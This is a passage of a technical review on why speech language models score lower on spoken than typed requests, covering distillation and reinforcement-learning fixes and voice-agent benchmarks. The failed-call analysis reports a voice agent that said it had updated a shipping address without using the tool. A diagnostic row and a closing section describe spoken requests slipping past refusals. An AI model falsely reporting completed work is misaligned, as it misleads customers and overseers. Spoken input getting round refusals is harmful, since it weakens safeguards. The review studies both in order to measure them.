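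Two other observations fit the length theory, though neither is strong evidence. Typing every word twice lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's typed score on BIG-Bench Hard from 62.4% to 56.2%, and typing every word eight times lowered the score to 53.5%. But the drop may have occurred because repeated words are unlike anything the model normally reads. Recordings of questions the model got wrong only in speech were longer than recordings of questions it got right in both forms, but by just 1.2 seconds out of about 23.

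### Hidden conversion to text

Some speech models seem to transcribe speech internally without being trained to. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines models trained on sentences with some words as text and others as speech codes. The models were trained only to predict the next code or word, and they continue a spoken sentence in speech.

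Sternberg and colleagues played them 282 short prompts with one obvious ending, such as "The capital of France is", and looked for the spoken words in the internal vectors. They used three methods:

- They read each layer through the model's output vocabulary.
- They compared its vectors with those that the same words produce as text.
- They trained a simple classifier to identify the word.

In a model built on Llama 3.2, the correct word was among the ten best candidates for 62%, 68% and 88% of the words respectively. The model's output vocabulary contains both speech codes and text. Speech codes dominated in about the first two layers and in the last few, with text dominant in between. In a prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, "London" became readable before anyone had said it.

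The measure is lenient because a word counts as found if it reaches the top ten in any layer, at any point while it is being spoken. But random words of similar frequency scored much lower, and the effect also appeared in 2,100 recordings of natural speech.

This behaviour seems to come from combining a pretrained text model with mixed sentences. When mixed sentences made up a third or two-thirds of the training data, reading the layers through the vocabulary recovered about 49% of the words. It recovered 3.8% without mixed sentences, and 2.2% with mixed sentences but no pretrained text model. Recovery also fell to 2.7% when mixed sentences made up five-sixths of the data.

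Models with more readable hidden text also knew more facts when tested in speech, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A pretrained text model could raise both, so the correlation doesn't show that the hidden text produces the knowledge. Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether removing or strengthening the hidden text changes the answers.

These findings make the remaining gap harder to explain. If a model internally converts speech to text and then uses the same layers that process typed text, it should answer both versions about equally well. Sternberg and colleagues do not settle the question, but they suggest that the internal transcript may contain errors, that transcription may take up processing the model needs for reasoning, or that the speech may remain too long.

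Some evidence suggests that the hidden text contains errors. The text for "lime" was sometimes "line", and the text often developed as a word went on, so that "Pakistan" began as "pack" and "kingdom" as "king". A wrong beginning could affect later processing even if the model corrects it, though the evidence so far consists of individual examples.

Billa tested how useful the hidden text is by extracting it from Ultravox's last layer and giving it to a separate copy of the same text model.

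| Task | Ultravox | Text model reading the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news stories | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Judging sentiment | 84.2 | 51.3 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 33.1 |

The hidden text was good enough to identify a topic but too poor to answer questions that depend on a negation or on how the words relate. Ultravox itself answered those questions far better, so its vectors must contain more than the readable words. Finding a word inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model has the equivalent of a typed sentence to reason from.

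A model that receives text avoids much of the gap. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, TextPro-SLM, whose input is a transcript with added information about the voice, had an average gap of 0.7 points on the six ordinary tests, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The conversion from sound to words is therefore a plausible cause, but the two models also differ in their training.

### Speaking the answer

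The replies discussed so far have mostly been text. When a model speaks, scoring the text and the sound of the same reply separately helps locate the fault. If only the sound is wrong, the cause is the pronunciation or the recogniser used for scoring. If the text is also wrong, but the model answers correctly when it only has to write, having to speak has changed the content. For instance, a product may shorten its reasoning to start talking sooner, which is how Lin and colleagues explain the gap in VERA.

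Choosing words directly in sound is much harder for a model than choosing them in text. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* isolates this difficulty with three versions of one small model, which produce only text, only speech, or text and speech side by side. All began as the same text model and trained on about 10,000 hours of speech or its transcripts. They then continued three-second openings, and a larger language model rated how predictable the continuations were. The measure is perplexity:

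perplexity = exp(−average log p)

Here p is the probability that the larger model gives each token of the continuation. A recogniser first transcribed the spoken continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that the larger model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower values indicate more coherent language.

| Training speech | Text only | Text and speech: its text | Text and speech: its speech | Speech only |
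|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied real recordings | 30.2 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| Audiobooks | 36.2 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 160.9 |
| Web text read by a synthesiser | 31.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 230.4 |

Writing text alongside the speech removes most of the difference between the speech-only and text-only models. The remaining loss is mainly in the text itself, which is less predictable than the text-only model's, perhaps because the same network must also produce sound. Turning the text into speech adds little further loss. In the last row, the speech scores better than the text it came from, probably because the recogniser replaced odd words with more common ones.

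The speech-only model's problem is choosing words, not forming sounds. With the varied recordings, both speaking models produced short sequences of speech sounds that matched real speech about equally well. The speech-only model stayed closer to the original speaker's voice (similarity of 0.47 against 0.41) and had slightly better predicted sound quality. Training it on 45,000 hours instead of 10,000 lowered its perplexity from 182 to 149, still nearly three times that of the model with text. The paper also cites an experiment that changed a model's output from text to speech sounds and then to learned speech codes. The largest loss came with the change to learned codes.

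These small models only continue sentences, so a tester can't use the figures to predict how many answers an assistant will get wrong. But the figures are a reason to check whether the assistant produces text along with its speech. Qwen2.5-Omni and Moshi both do, so they already avoid most of this loss, while a model that produces speech alone probably doesn't.

Reasoning in speech does not necessarily make answers less accurate. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), versions of Moshi were trained to reason in either text or speech before answering school mathematics problems. Their accuracy was similar, but reasoning took an average of 119 tokens in text and 369 in speech. A limit on reply length that is high enough for written reasoning could therefore cut off spoken reasoning and cause a gap in accuracy.

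### Which test to run first

Several causes can be present in the same model, so a positive result in one row of this table doesn't rule out the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The score barely changes when the audio does | The model can't do the task, or doesn't use the recording | Replace the recordings, and try easier questions |
| The typed score is well below that of the original text model | Forgetting | Give both models the same typed requests |
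| A cascade also scores well below typed input | Wrong words or lost layout | Retype the original words in the recogniser's layout |
| A cascade nearly matches typed input, but direct speech does not | The model's own processing of speech | Have the model answer its own transcript |
| Noise harms the model much more than a matched cascade | Mishearing | Add background voices at several levels |
| Spoken questions get much shorter replies than typed ones | The model skips its reasoning | Ask for written reasoning in both versions |
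| Failures cluster in questions with several people or objects | The model loses track of them | Ask for a list first, and compare with a general reasoning prompt |
| The transcript is right but the answer is wrong | Weak speech representations or a late divergence | Compare CKA and answer margins layer by layer |
| The model refuses a typed request but answers it when spoken | Speech fails to trigger the refusal mechanism | Compare both versions along the refusal direction |
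| Written replies are right but spoken ones are wrong | Producing speech | Score the text and the sound of the same reply |

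## Reducing the gap by training and prompting

The speech-text gap also shrinks when a model gets worse at typed requests, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. In *X-OPD*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni in several ways on the same data. The table shows its average scores across Big Bench Audio, Audio MultiChallenge and VoiceBench. The last column is the original text model's typed score minus the spoken score.

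| Version of Qwen3-Omni | Typed | Spoken | Gap | Gap from the original text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.76 | 66.15 | 3.61 | 6.52 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.54 | 61.74 | 1.80 | 10.94 |
| After X-OPD | 72.23 | 70.28 | 1.95 | 2.40 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers, halved the gap but lowered both the spoken and typed scores. It narrowed the gap slightly more than X-OPD, which raised both scores. On Big Bench Audio, the spoken score after fine-tuning was 2.2 points higher than the typed score, mostly because the typed score fell from 92.1 to 85.3.

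Judging a claimed reduction therefore takes four scores, typed and spoken, before and after:

change in gap = (typed after − typed before) − (spoken after − spoken before)

For fine-tuning, this is −6.22 − (−4.41), or −1.81 points. Both brackets are negative, so the smaller gap is no gain to anyone.

Cao and colleagues report that X-OPD cut the average relative drop for speech from 11.29% to 3.43%, which corresponds to the 6.52 and 2.40 points in the last column.

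### Distillation from the text route

Distillation trains one model, or one input route, to reproduce the outputs of another. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) use it to reduce two problems that they think cause the gap. The first is forgetting, where the speech model no longer predicts typed text as the original text model did. The second is misalignment, where the speech model predicts different next words for the same passage in speech and in text.

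They measure both with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q that two predictions give to each possible next token:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose the first prediction gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical.

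| Fault | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | original text model, from text | speech model, from text |
| Misalignment | speech model, from text | speech model, from speech |

Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of one small model and compared each version's misalignment and forgetting with its scores. Misalignment accounted for 75% of the variation in spoken scores, and forgetting for 74% of the variation in typed ones. For a given level of misalignment, forgetting added almost nothing to the prediction of the spoken score. This is a correlation, but it suggests that protecting a model's text ability is not enough to make it good at speech.

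Their method, SALAD, has two stages. The first works like this:

1. Take recorded speech with its transcript, and turn the passage into alternating stretches of text (10 to 30 words) and sound (5 to 15 words).
2. Give the plain transcript to a fixed copy of the original text model, and the mixed version to the speech model.
3. Wherever the next token is text, compute the divergence between the two predictions.
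4. Adjust the speech model's adapter and language model to reduce the divergence. The speech encoder stays as it is.

Standard training only raises the probability of the word that came next. On audiobooks and conversational recordings, more of that training made misalignment worse. More distillation on the same recordings reduced misalignment, but the fitted curve levels off at 0.13, compared with 0.04 for synthetic speech made from educational web pages. The audiobooks and conversations cover too few subjects, so the model trains on little speech about topics such as chemistry.

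The second stage adds speech on the missing topics. Cuervo and colleagues sorted web text into 128 topics, synthesised speech from a small sample of each, and measured the misalignment. They then drew more text from the topics where it was high, weighting each topic by its misalignment to the fifth power, so a passage from a topic with twice the misalignment was 32 times as likely to be chosen. The extra speech came to about 1,400 hours, or 1% of the amount of natural speech. It raised the smaller model's score on OpenBookQA's science questions from 65.5% to 76.7%, while the same amount of randomly chosen text raised it to 71.9%.

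After training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 76.9% typed and 72.0% spoken on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, a gap of 4.9 points. The 7-billion one scored 82.2% and 75.4%, a gap of 6.8 points. Both typed scores are slightly above those of the original text models, so there was no sign of forgetting. A cascade of Whisper and the same 7-billion text model scored 79.4%, so the cascade is still better when only the words matter.

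SALAD's first stage used 141,612 hours of speech. Cuervo and colleagues estimate that this is less than a tenth of what Qwen2.5-Omni needed. They also worked with text models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so their results provide little evidence about instruction following.

### Learning from the model's own answers

During this kind of distillation, the speech model always continues a correct text. In use it has to continue its own, including any mistake it has just made. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the model write the answer and having the teacher judge each token. In X-OPD, the steps are as follows:

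1. Qwen3-Omni writes four answers to a request.
2. The original text model reads the typed request and each answer, and gives a probability for every token in it.
3. Each token gets a score, called its advantage.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

advantage = log p(token | typed request, answer so far), from the teacher − log p(token | spoken request, answer so far), from the student

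If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. Half of the training signal comes from a second version of this score, in which the student also receives the typed request. This helps the student recover lost text ability.

The training set was small, with 27,847 requests and 232 hours of synthetic speech. On Big Bench Audio, the spoken score rose from 85.7% to 93.4% and the typed score from 92.1% to 96.9%. But training on typed requests alone raised the spoken score to 91.8%, which was about four-fifths of the full spoken gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better language model, and the speech half of the method added the rest.

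In this study, ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered the typed score on Big Bench Audio to 86.2%, although the teacher scored 97.7%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the teacher's answers and the student's own. They also trained the competing methods with X-OPD's settings, which may have suited those methods poorly and contributed to the drop. Ordinary distillation doesn't always lower typed scores, since SALAD used it and preserved them.

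Two later papers apply distillation to models that speak their replies. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the accuracy a model loses when it has to produce sound along with its text. The student answers a spoken question in text and sound, and a teacher that writes only text scores the answer with the sound removed. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026), the original text model reads a transcript of the conversation so far and supplies target probabilities wherever the speech model predicts text. Some training batches contain only text to guard against forgetting.

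### Rewarding answers that resemble typed ones

Reinforcement learning lets a model try several answers and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, use it in a method called TARS. For each multiple-choice question, the model writes four answers to the typed version and four to the spoken one. The reward for a spoken answer is

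R = R(correct) + 0.5 × R(format) + R(internal) + R(meaning)

The first term is 1 if the answer gives the right option, and the second is 1 if it follows the required format; otherwise each is 0. The other two terms compare the answer with a correct answer to the typed version of the question. For R(internal), Wang and colleagues average the model's vectors over each answer at every layer, then take the mean cosine similarity across layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For R(meaning), a separate small model turns each answer into a single vector, and the reward is the similarity of the two vectors. Answers to typed questions are scored on only the first two terms.

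If all four spoken answers pick a wrong option in the right format, each would earn 0.5 without the similarity terms, and the model would have nothing to learn from. If the similarity terms add 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, the totals run from 1.7 to 2.0, and the update favours the last answer, which is still wrong but closest to a correct one. The update compares each answer only with the average for its own mode. With a shared average, the typed answers would usually score higher, and the model would learn to avoid most of its replies to speech.

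Training used 9,953 questions, or 203 hours of synthetic speech, and adjusted a small set of added weights. Averaged over OpenBookQA and VoiceBench's MMSU, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 76.17% to 78.56% on typed questions and from 71.30% to 76.84% on spoken ones, which cut its gap from 4.87 to 1.72 points. Phi-4-MM, an internal Microsoft model larger than the public Phi-4-multimodal, rose from 78.39% to 83.82% on typed questions and from 63.23% to 79.80% on spoken ones, which cut its gap from 15.16 to 4.02 points.

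Wang and colleagues summarize the second result as a recovery rate of 100.45%, which is the new spoken score divided by the original text model's typed score of 79.44%. But the trained model still scores 4 points higher when the question is typed, so the gap has not closed.

A distillation baseline built on the same text model as Qwen2.5-Omni reached 72.87% on spoken requests and 76.89% on typed ones, which put it 4 points below TARS on speech. AlignChat scored 77.57% on spoken requests, slightly more than TARS. It trains only the part that converts speech into the text model's input and leaves the text model unchanged, so reinforcement learning is evidently not the only way to reach this accuracy on speech.

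Separate tests of the ingredients show where the gains came from.

| Version | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-MM, default | 78.10 | 63.16 | 14.94 |
| With a prompt to reason step by step | 78.50 | 70.06 | 8.44 |
| Reinforcement learning on typed questions only | 83.76 | 76.86 | 6.90 |
| TARS | 83.56 | 79.57 | 3.99 |

The prompt alone removed 6.5 points of the gap, without any training. Training on typed questions alone produced more than four-fifths of the total gain on speech, much as in X-OPD. The similarity rewards then removed another 3 points. The model's word error rate in transcribing speech stayed at about 4.2%, so its speech recognition had not improved.

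The similarity rewards did not help Qwen2.5-Omni overall. The prompt raised its spoken score to 74.50%, reinforcement learning on correctness and format raised it to 77.10%, and the full method reached 76.84%. Rewarding similar meaning alone gave 77.71%. The differences among the last three scores are small, since one OpenBookQA question changes the average by 0.11 points.

The reduction also may not extend far beyond exam questions read by a speech synthesiser. On SD-QA, a set of factual questions recorded by people with varied accents, TARS raised Phi-4-MM's score from 41.77% to 44.30% on typed questions and from 39.42% to 41.95% on spoken ones, so the gap stayed at 2.35 points. More encouragingly, X-OPD reduced the gap on Audio MultiChallenge, which uses human recordings, from 2.6 to 0.5 points.

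### Giving the text model a transcript

TextPro-SLM, the model from *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, uses a modified Whisper to transcribe speech. Whisper also produces a vector for each token of the transcript, describing how the speaker said it. During training, a second network reconstructs the spectrogram from these vectors so that they retain information about the sound. By default, the text model receives the average of the vectors followed by the ordinary transcript.

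Distillation then adapts the text model to this input. A synthesiser reads text questions aloud, the modified Whisper transcribes them, the original text model answers the transcripts, and the new model learns to produce the same answers. This took 295 hours of speech. Training the model to recognise emotion, age, gender and accent took another 695 hours. These 990 hours exclude the 1,000 hours of speech used to adapt Whisper and the 680,000 hours used to train it originally.

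Two variants help explain the small average gap on the six ordinary tests:

| Version | Spoken | Gap from the original text model |
|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM | 82.5 | 0.7 |
| Same transcripts, untouched text model | 79.7 | 3.6 |
| Trained on voice characteristics only | 69.9 | 13.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the transcript, and distillation adds about 3 points by adapting the text model to the recogniser's output. Training on emotion and similar features without distillation severely reduced performance. The average gap is smaller partly because TextPro-SLM beat its text model by 1.6 points on PIQA. Without that test, the average gap is 1.1 points. The gap is still 4.2 points on the exam questions in VoiceBench's MMSU.

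On mathematics, the gap was 0.7 points at elementary level, 3.5 at high school level and 10.9 at college level. The college set has only about 46 questions, so a gap of 10.9 points amounts to just five questions. The paper reports no typed score for the trained model, so that model's gap between typed and spoken input is unknown.

The approach keeps a cascade's main weakness. A misheard number looks like any other number in the transcript, and the averaged vector is unlikely to correct it.

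### Training on the text model's own words

When a speech model learns from answers that people or another model wrote, it picks up their style as well as the link between sound and meaning. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeSTA2*, remove that source of forgetting by having the text model write its own training targets:

1. Describe each recording in text, with its transcript and labels such as the speaker's gender and emotion.
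2. Give the description to the text model with the question "What can you hear from the audio?" and keep its answer.
3. Give the recording to the speech model with the same question, and train it to produce that answer.
4. Update only the adapter between the speech encoder and the text model.

DeSTA2 trained 22 million weights on 155 hours of audio, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as its text model. The text model never changes, so its typed answers can't deteriorate, which accounts for much of DeSTA2's low forgetting rate on Speech-IFEval. DeSTA2 also passes Whisper's transcript to the text model along with the adapter's output, so, like TextPro-SLM, it doesn't have to get every word from the audio.

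A comparison in the same study supports training a model on its own words. When the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote questions and answers about the same recordings, the trained model scored 50% on a broad set of speech tasks, compared with 57% for DeSTA2. Cao and colleagues also got worse results from a larger teacher, so a stronger teacher evidently doesn't make up for a poor match with the student.

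The successor, *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), extends the recipe to 7,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds, with thousands of different prompts. It scored 74.5 on VoiceBench, compared with 77.5 for a cascade with the same recogniser and text model. It trailed the cascade by 10.4 points on factual questions and 3.1 on following instructions, but led by 1.5 on OpenBookQA. Keeping the text model intact preserves what it can do with typed input, but doesn't ensure that it handles speech equally well.

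### Reasoning before the question ends

Written reasoning can help a full-duplex model too. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, researchers at Meta trained Moshi on spoken versions of about 690,000 questions with worked solutions. The model transcribes the user's words about half a second after hearing them. It then writes out its reasoning, which the user never hears, and speaks the answer.

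Moshi's average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions rose from 21.4% to 53.3%. Without a running transcript of what the model heard, accuracy reached only 41.7%, so the transcript accounted for more than a third of the gain. Training on questions and answers without any reasoning lowered Moshi's accuracy on school mathematics from 8.7% to 3.5%. The model improved on spoken questions, but there are no typed scores for it to show whether the gap narrowed.

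Written and spoken reasoning were about equally accurate, but both delay the answer. At Moshi's pace of one step every 80 milliseconds, the 119 tokens of written reasoning leave the listener in silence for about 9.5 seconds. The 369 tokens of spoken reasoning take about 30 seconds, though the listener can hear the reasoning during that time.

To shorten the wait, the researchers taught the model to start reasoning while the user is still talking. In "What's the capital of France, Lyon or Paris?", it has all it needs at "France". They locate such points in the training data with a measure of how complete a question is after its first p words:

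completeness(p) = 1 − D(full question ‖ first p words) / D(full question ‖ no words)

Here D is the same divergence as before, and another language model supplies the probabilities of the known reasoning and answer. If D falls from 8 with no words to 0.4 after ten words, the question is 95% complete. In the training examples, the reasoning starts where completeness first passes a threshold. A second round of training uses pairs of the model's own replies and favours the one in each pair that is correct and shorter.

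With a threshold of 75%, this second round cut the delay before the spoken reply by an average of 30 tokens, or about 2.4 seconds. The paper reports a saving of about 70% without loss of accuracy. The saving was 74% to 76% on three of the six test sets, but 36% on school mathematics, where reasoning takes longest. Accuracy was maintained only relative to the same early-starting model before the second round. Average accuracy on the five reasoning sets was 43.5%, about 10 points below the 53.3% of the model that waits for the end of the question.

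The effect of prompting on the gap depends on the task. Asking Phi-4-MM to reason step by step helped mostly on spoken exam questions, and listing the people helped mostly on spoken truth-telling puzzles. On SD-QA, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the typed score by 3.4 points but the spoken score by only 0.2, so the gap grew from 2.4 to 5.6 points. It also lowered the score on questions about tone of voice from 56.7% to 51.5%.

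### How the methods compare

The table gives scores before and after training where both exist. For models built directly from a text model, the first typed score is the text model's own.

| Method and model | Speech used in training | Tests | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD, 7B | about 143,000 hours | six, knowledge and reasoning | 81.6 → 82.2 | 75.4 | 6.8 |
| X-OPD, Qwen3-Omni | 232 hours | three benchmarks | 69.76 → 72.23 | 66.15 → 70.28 | 3.61 → 1.95 |
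| TARS, Qwen2.5-Omni | 203 hours | MMSU, OpenBookQA | 76.17 → 78.56 | 71.30 → 76.84 | 4.87 → 1.72 |
| TARS, Phi-4-MM | 203 hours | MMSU, OpenBookQA | 78.39 → 83.82 | 63.23 → 79.80 | 15.16 → 4.02 |
| TextPro-SLM, 7B | 990 hours (295 for distillation) | six, knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 → not reported | 82.5 | 0.7 from the original text model |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7,000 hours of audio | MMSU, OpenBookQA | 73.27, unchanged | 67.47 | 5.80 |
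| Written reasoning, Moshi | about 690,000 questions | five, reasoning | – | 21.4 → 53.3 | not measurable |

The gaps can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests and text models differ. The two scores for DeSTA2.5-Audio also come from separate runs, so its gap is approximate. The hours aren't comparable either. X-OPD and TARS need only about 200 hours because they correct models that can already handle speech, whereas SALAD starts from a text model that has never been given audio.

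For a team with a finished speech model, the cheapest experiment is to train it further on typed requests and measure its spoken and typed scores again. In two independent studies, this training alone produced most of the gains on spoken requests. For a team starting from a text model, TextPro-SLM has the best result for the amount of data used, provided that its recogniser works well on the intended users' speech.

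### Whether refusals carry over

None of these studies compares a model's refusals of typed and spoken requests before and after training. The closest evidence is from DeSTA2.5-Audio, which refused 98.27% of VoiceBench's 520 spoken harmful requests, one more request than the matching cascade (98.08%). This suggests that a model still refuses openly harmful requests when its text model is left unchanged, but there are no results for borderline requests or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Cao and colleagues include the same harmful requests in their VoiceBench average but don't report a separate score for them, so a change in refusals could go unnoticed.

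Some methods would probably carry refusals over to spoken requests better than others. Distillation can copy the teacher's refusals if the training requests include some that the teacher refuses. TARS trains only on multiple-choice questions and rewards picking an option, so the model gets no practice in refusing and might become more inclined to answer. SALAD's teacher was not trained as an assistant, so it may give the student few refusals to copy.

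Testing this would take little extra work. A team that already runs typed and spoken benchmarks before and after training can add matched pairs of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes to all four runs. If training makes spoken refusals more like typed ones, the model should less often refuse a request in one mode and answer it in the other, while its typed decisions stay the same.

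## Judging a voice assistant before relying on it

The typed and spoken versions of one product can run on different models, so a good score for one may not apply to the other. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live handles the spoken conversation and passes harder requests to a text model that depends on the user's settings. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, the Instant setting used GPT-5.5 Instant, while Medium and High used GPT-5.5 Thinking with more reasoning effort. Free accounts got a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which passed harder requests to GPT-5.5 Instant. Two people asking the same question aloud could therefore get answers from different systems, so a buyer should check which models and settings produced a published score before relying on it.

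### What people use speech for

Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, paid 484 people to try voice assistants on a site called Talk Arena. Participants could ask for anything they would expect such an assistant to do. In 77% of usage, people spoke mainly for efficiency rather than to convey something only sound can carry. The researchers also sorted 100 recordings by hand. Fifty were requests for knowledge, 17 for advice and 10 for a task, which adds up to the same 77%. The rest were chat (16) and other requests (7).

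A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 points, and people paid to try a website may not behave as people do at home. The right answer to some requests for advice also depends on how upset the speaker sounds. Still, for most of what these participants asked, the answer to the same words typed is a fair standard for judging the answer to the spoken request. They rarely asked about mathematics or programming, so a gap measured on competition problems matters less to users like these than one measured on factual questions.

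Li and colleagues had participants read replies from two unnamed systems and choose the better one. Participants most often preferred a cascade of Whisper and Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the six systems, although GPT-4o did best on the benchmarks. In 100 of the explanations participants gave for their choices, 31% mentioned the level of detail and only 11% mentioned accuracy. None of the 20 benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the preferences. A buyer therefore can't infer accuracy from people's preferences or predict those preferences from a benchmark.

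### Customer service by phone

An assistant that changes an order or a booking has to do more than answer a question. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks from a text benchmark (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom). In one task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order, apply the shop's rules and make the changes with the right tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

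GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. In the "clean" condition, the customer has an American accent and waits their turn to speak. The "realistic" condition adds other accents, background noise, brief audio dropouts, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. Both conditions use telephone-quality sound. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. For the voice agents, it gives the clean result first, then the realistic one.

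| Domain | GPT-5, typed | GPT-4.1, typed | OpenAI voice | Google voice | xAI voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 71 → 45 | 45 → 30 | 48 → 39 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 → 40 | 28 → 30 | 46 → 36 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 28 → 21 | 20 → 18 | 58 → 40 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 49 → 35 | 31 → 26 | 51 → 38 |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while the voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Ray and colleagues conclude that voice agents retain 30% to 45% of text capability in realistic conditions. That range describes the choice facing a customer in early 2026 well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speech on a model.

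Neither text model is a typed version of any of the voice agents, so the effect of speech could be larger or smaller than any difference in the table. Scores differed widely even between the two text models. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 31 points below GPT-5 on typed requests. With clean audio, xAI's voice agent scored only 3 points below GPT-4.1 on average, and 24 points above it in telecom.

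The typed and spoken tests differ in other ways. The spoken customer hesitates and gives shorter replies. Voice agents get extra instructions to have customers spell out names and email addresses, and they have to keep the conversation going while they work. A language model checks what voice agents told the customer, whereas the text benchmark looks for matching words. Ray and colleagues did not test a cascade with GPT-5 as its text model, which would have separated the effect of speech from the choice of model.

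The drop from clean to realistic audio is a better controlled comparison, because the voice agent stays the same. Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time in the retail tasks. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by 1. Interruptions and other changes to turn-taking lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points and Google's by 11. xAI's score rose by 4, probably by chance, given that there were 114 tasks. The accents were synthetic, so these results are more a reason to test with one's own callers than a guide to which product to buy.

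### What went wrong in the failed calls

Two people examined 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious error in each. One group of calls came from tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both completed in text but that most of the voice agents failed with clean audio. The other came from tasks that most of the voice agents completed with clean audio but failed in realistic conditions.

| First serious error | Failed with clean audio | Failed in realistic conditions |
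|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent did not respond, or misjudged whose turn it was | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The agent was at fault in 79% of the first group and 90% of the second. Mishearing was the first error in fewer than a quarter of the clean failures and a third of the realistic ones, so better speech recognition alone would not have prevented most of them. But when agents did mishear, it was often at a critical point. They got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out, and then couldn't identify the customer or do anything else.

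Invented results are a particular danger for a buyer because the call can sound successful. In one call, the agent said it had updated the shipping address but had not used the tool for doing so. Anyone who scored only the conversation would have passed it.

The simulated customer caused 21% of the failures in the first group, so some of the measured loss comes from the test. That share doesn't apply to all failed calls, because the researchers chose tasks on which text models did well and voice agents did badly.

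### Scores since March 2026

Voice agents have improved quickly. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports in a later account, *𝜏-voice*, that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra describes the latest step as a 29-point gain, which matches xAI's earlier score of 38% in realistic conditions. It puts the best text models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) at about 85%.

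But when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test in June, the same Grok model scored 52.1%, 15 points lower than in Sierra's results. Both organizations use the same tasks, so the difference probably comes from how they ran the calls. That difference is larger than the one between many competing products, so a buyer should compare only scores from the same set of runs.

By 16 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had a new best score of 79.9%. The table below shows some of its results. "Live calls" are simpler jobs that people did by talking to the assistant, and the cost is for an hour of the user's speech.

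| System | τ-Voice (%) | Live calls (%) | Seconds to first audio | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1, high effort | 79.9 | 92.3 | 0.61 | 4.20 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 74.5 | 87.4 | 1.34 | 5.83 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6 | 94.8 | 0.81 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6 | 89.1 | 1.35 | 3.50 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 59.3 | 90.9 | 1.24 | 4.47 |
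| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 45.7 | 91.5 | 1.21 | 10.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1 | 93.2 | 1.18 | 0.84 |

Most of the τ-Voice scores are averages of three runs, but the two for GPT-Live-1 come from a single run and the one for GPT-Realtime-2.1 from two. With 278 tasks, a score from one run has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so GPT-Live-1 with Astra may not really be worse than Phonic 1.

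Artificial Analysis says results from τ-Voice 1.0 and 2.0 are not comparable. The new version has 50 tasks per domain and a different simulated customer, and it gives GPT-Live extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its text model. A week later, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, labelled its charts "τ-Voice 2.0", but its summary table still had the scores above. Those scores are therefore most likely from version 1.0.

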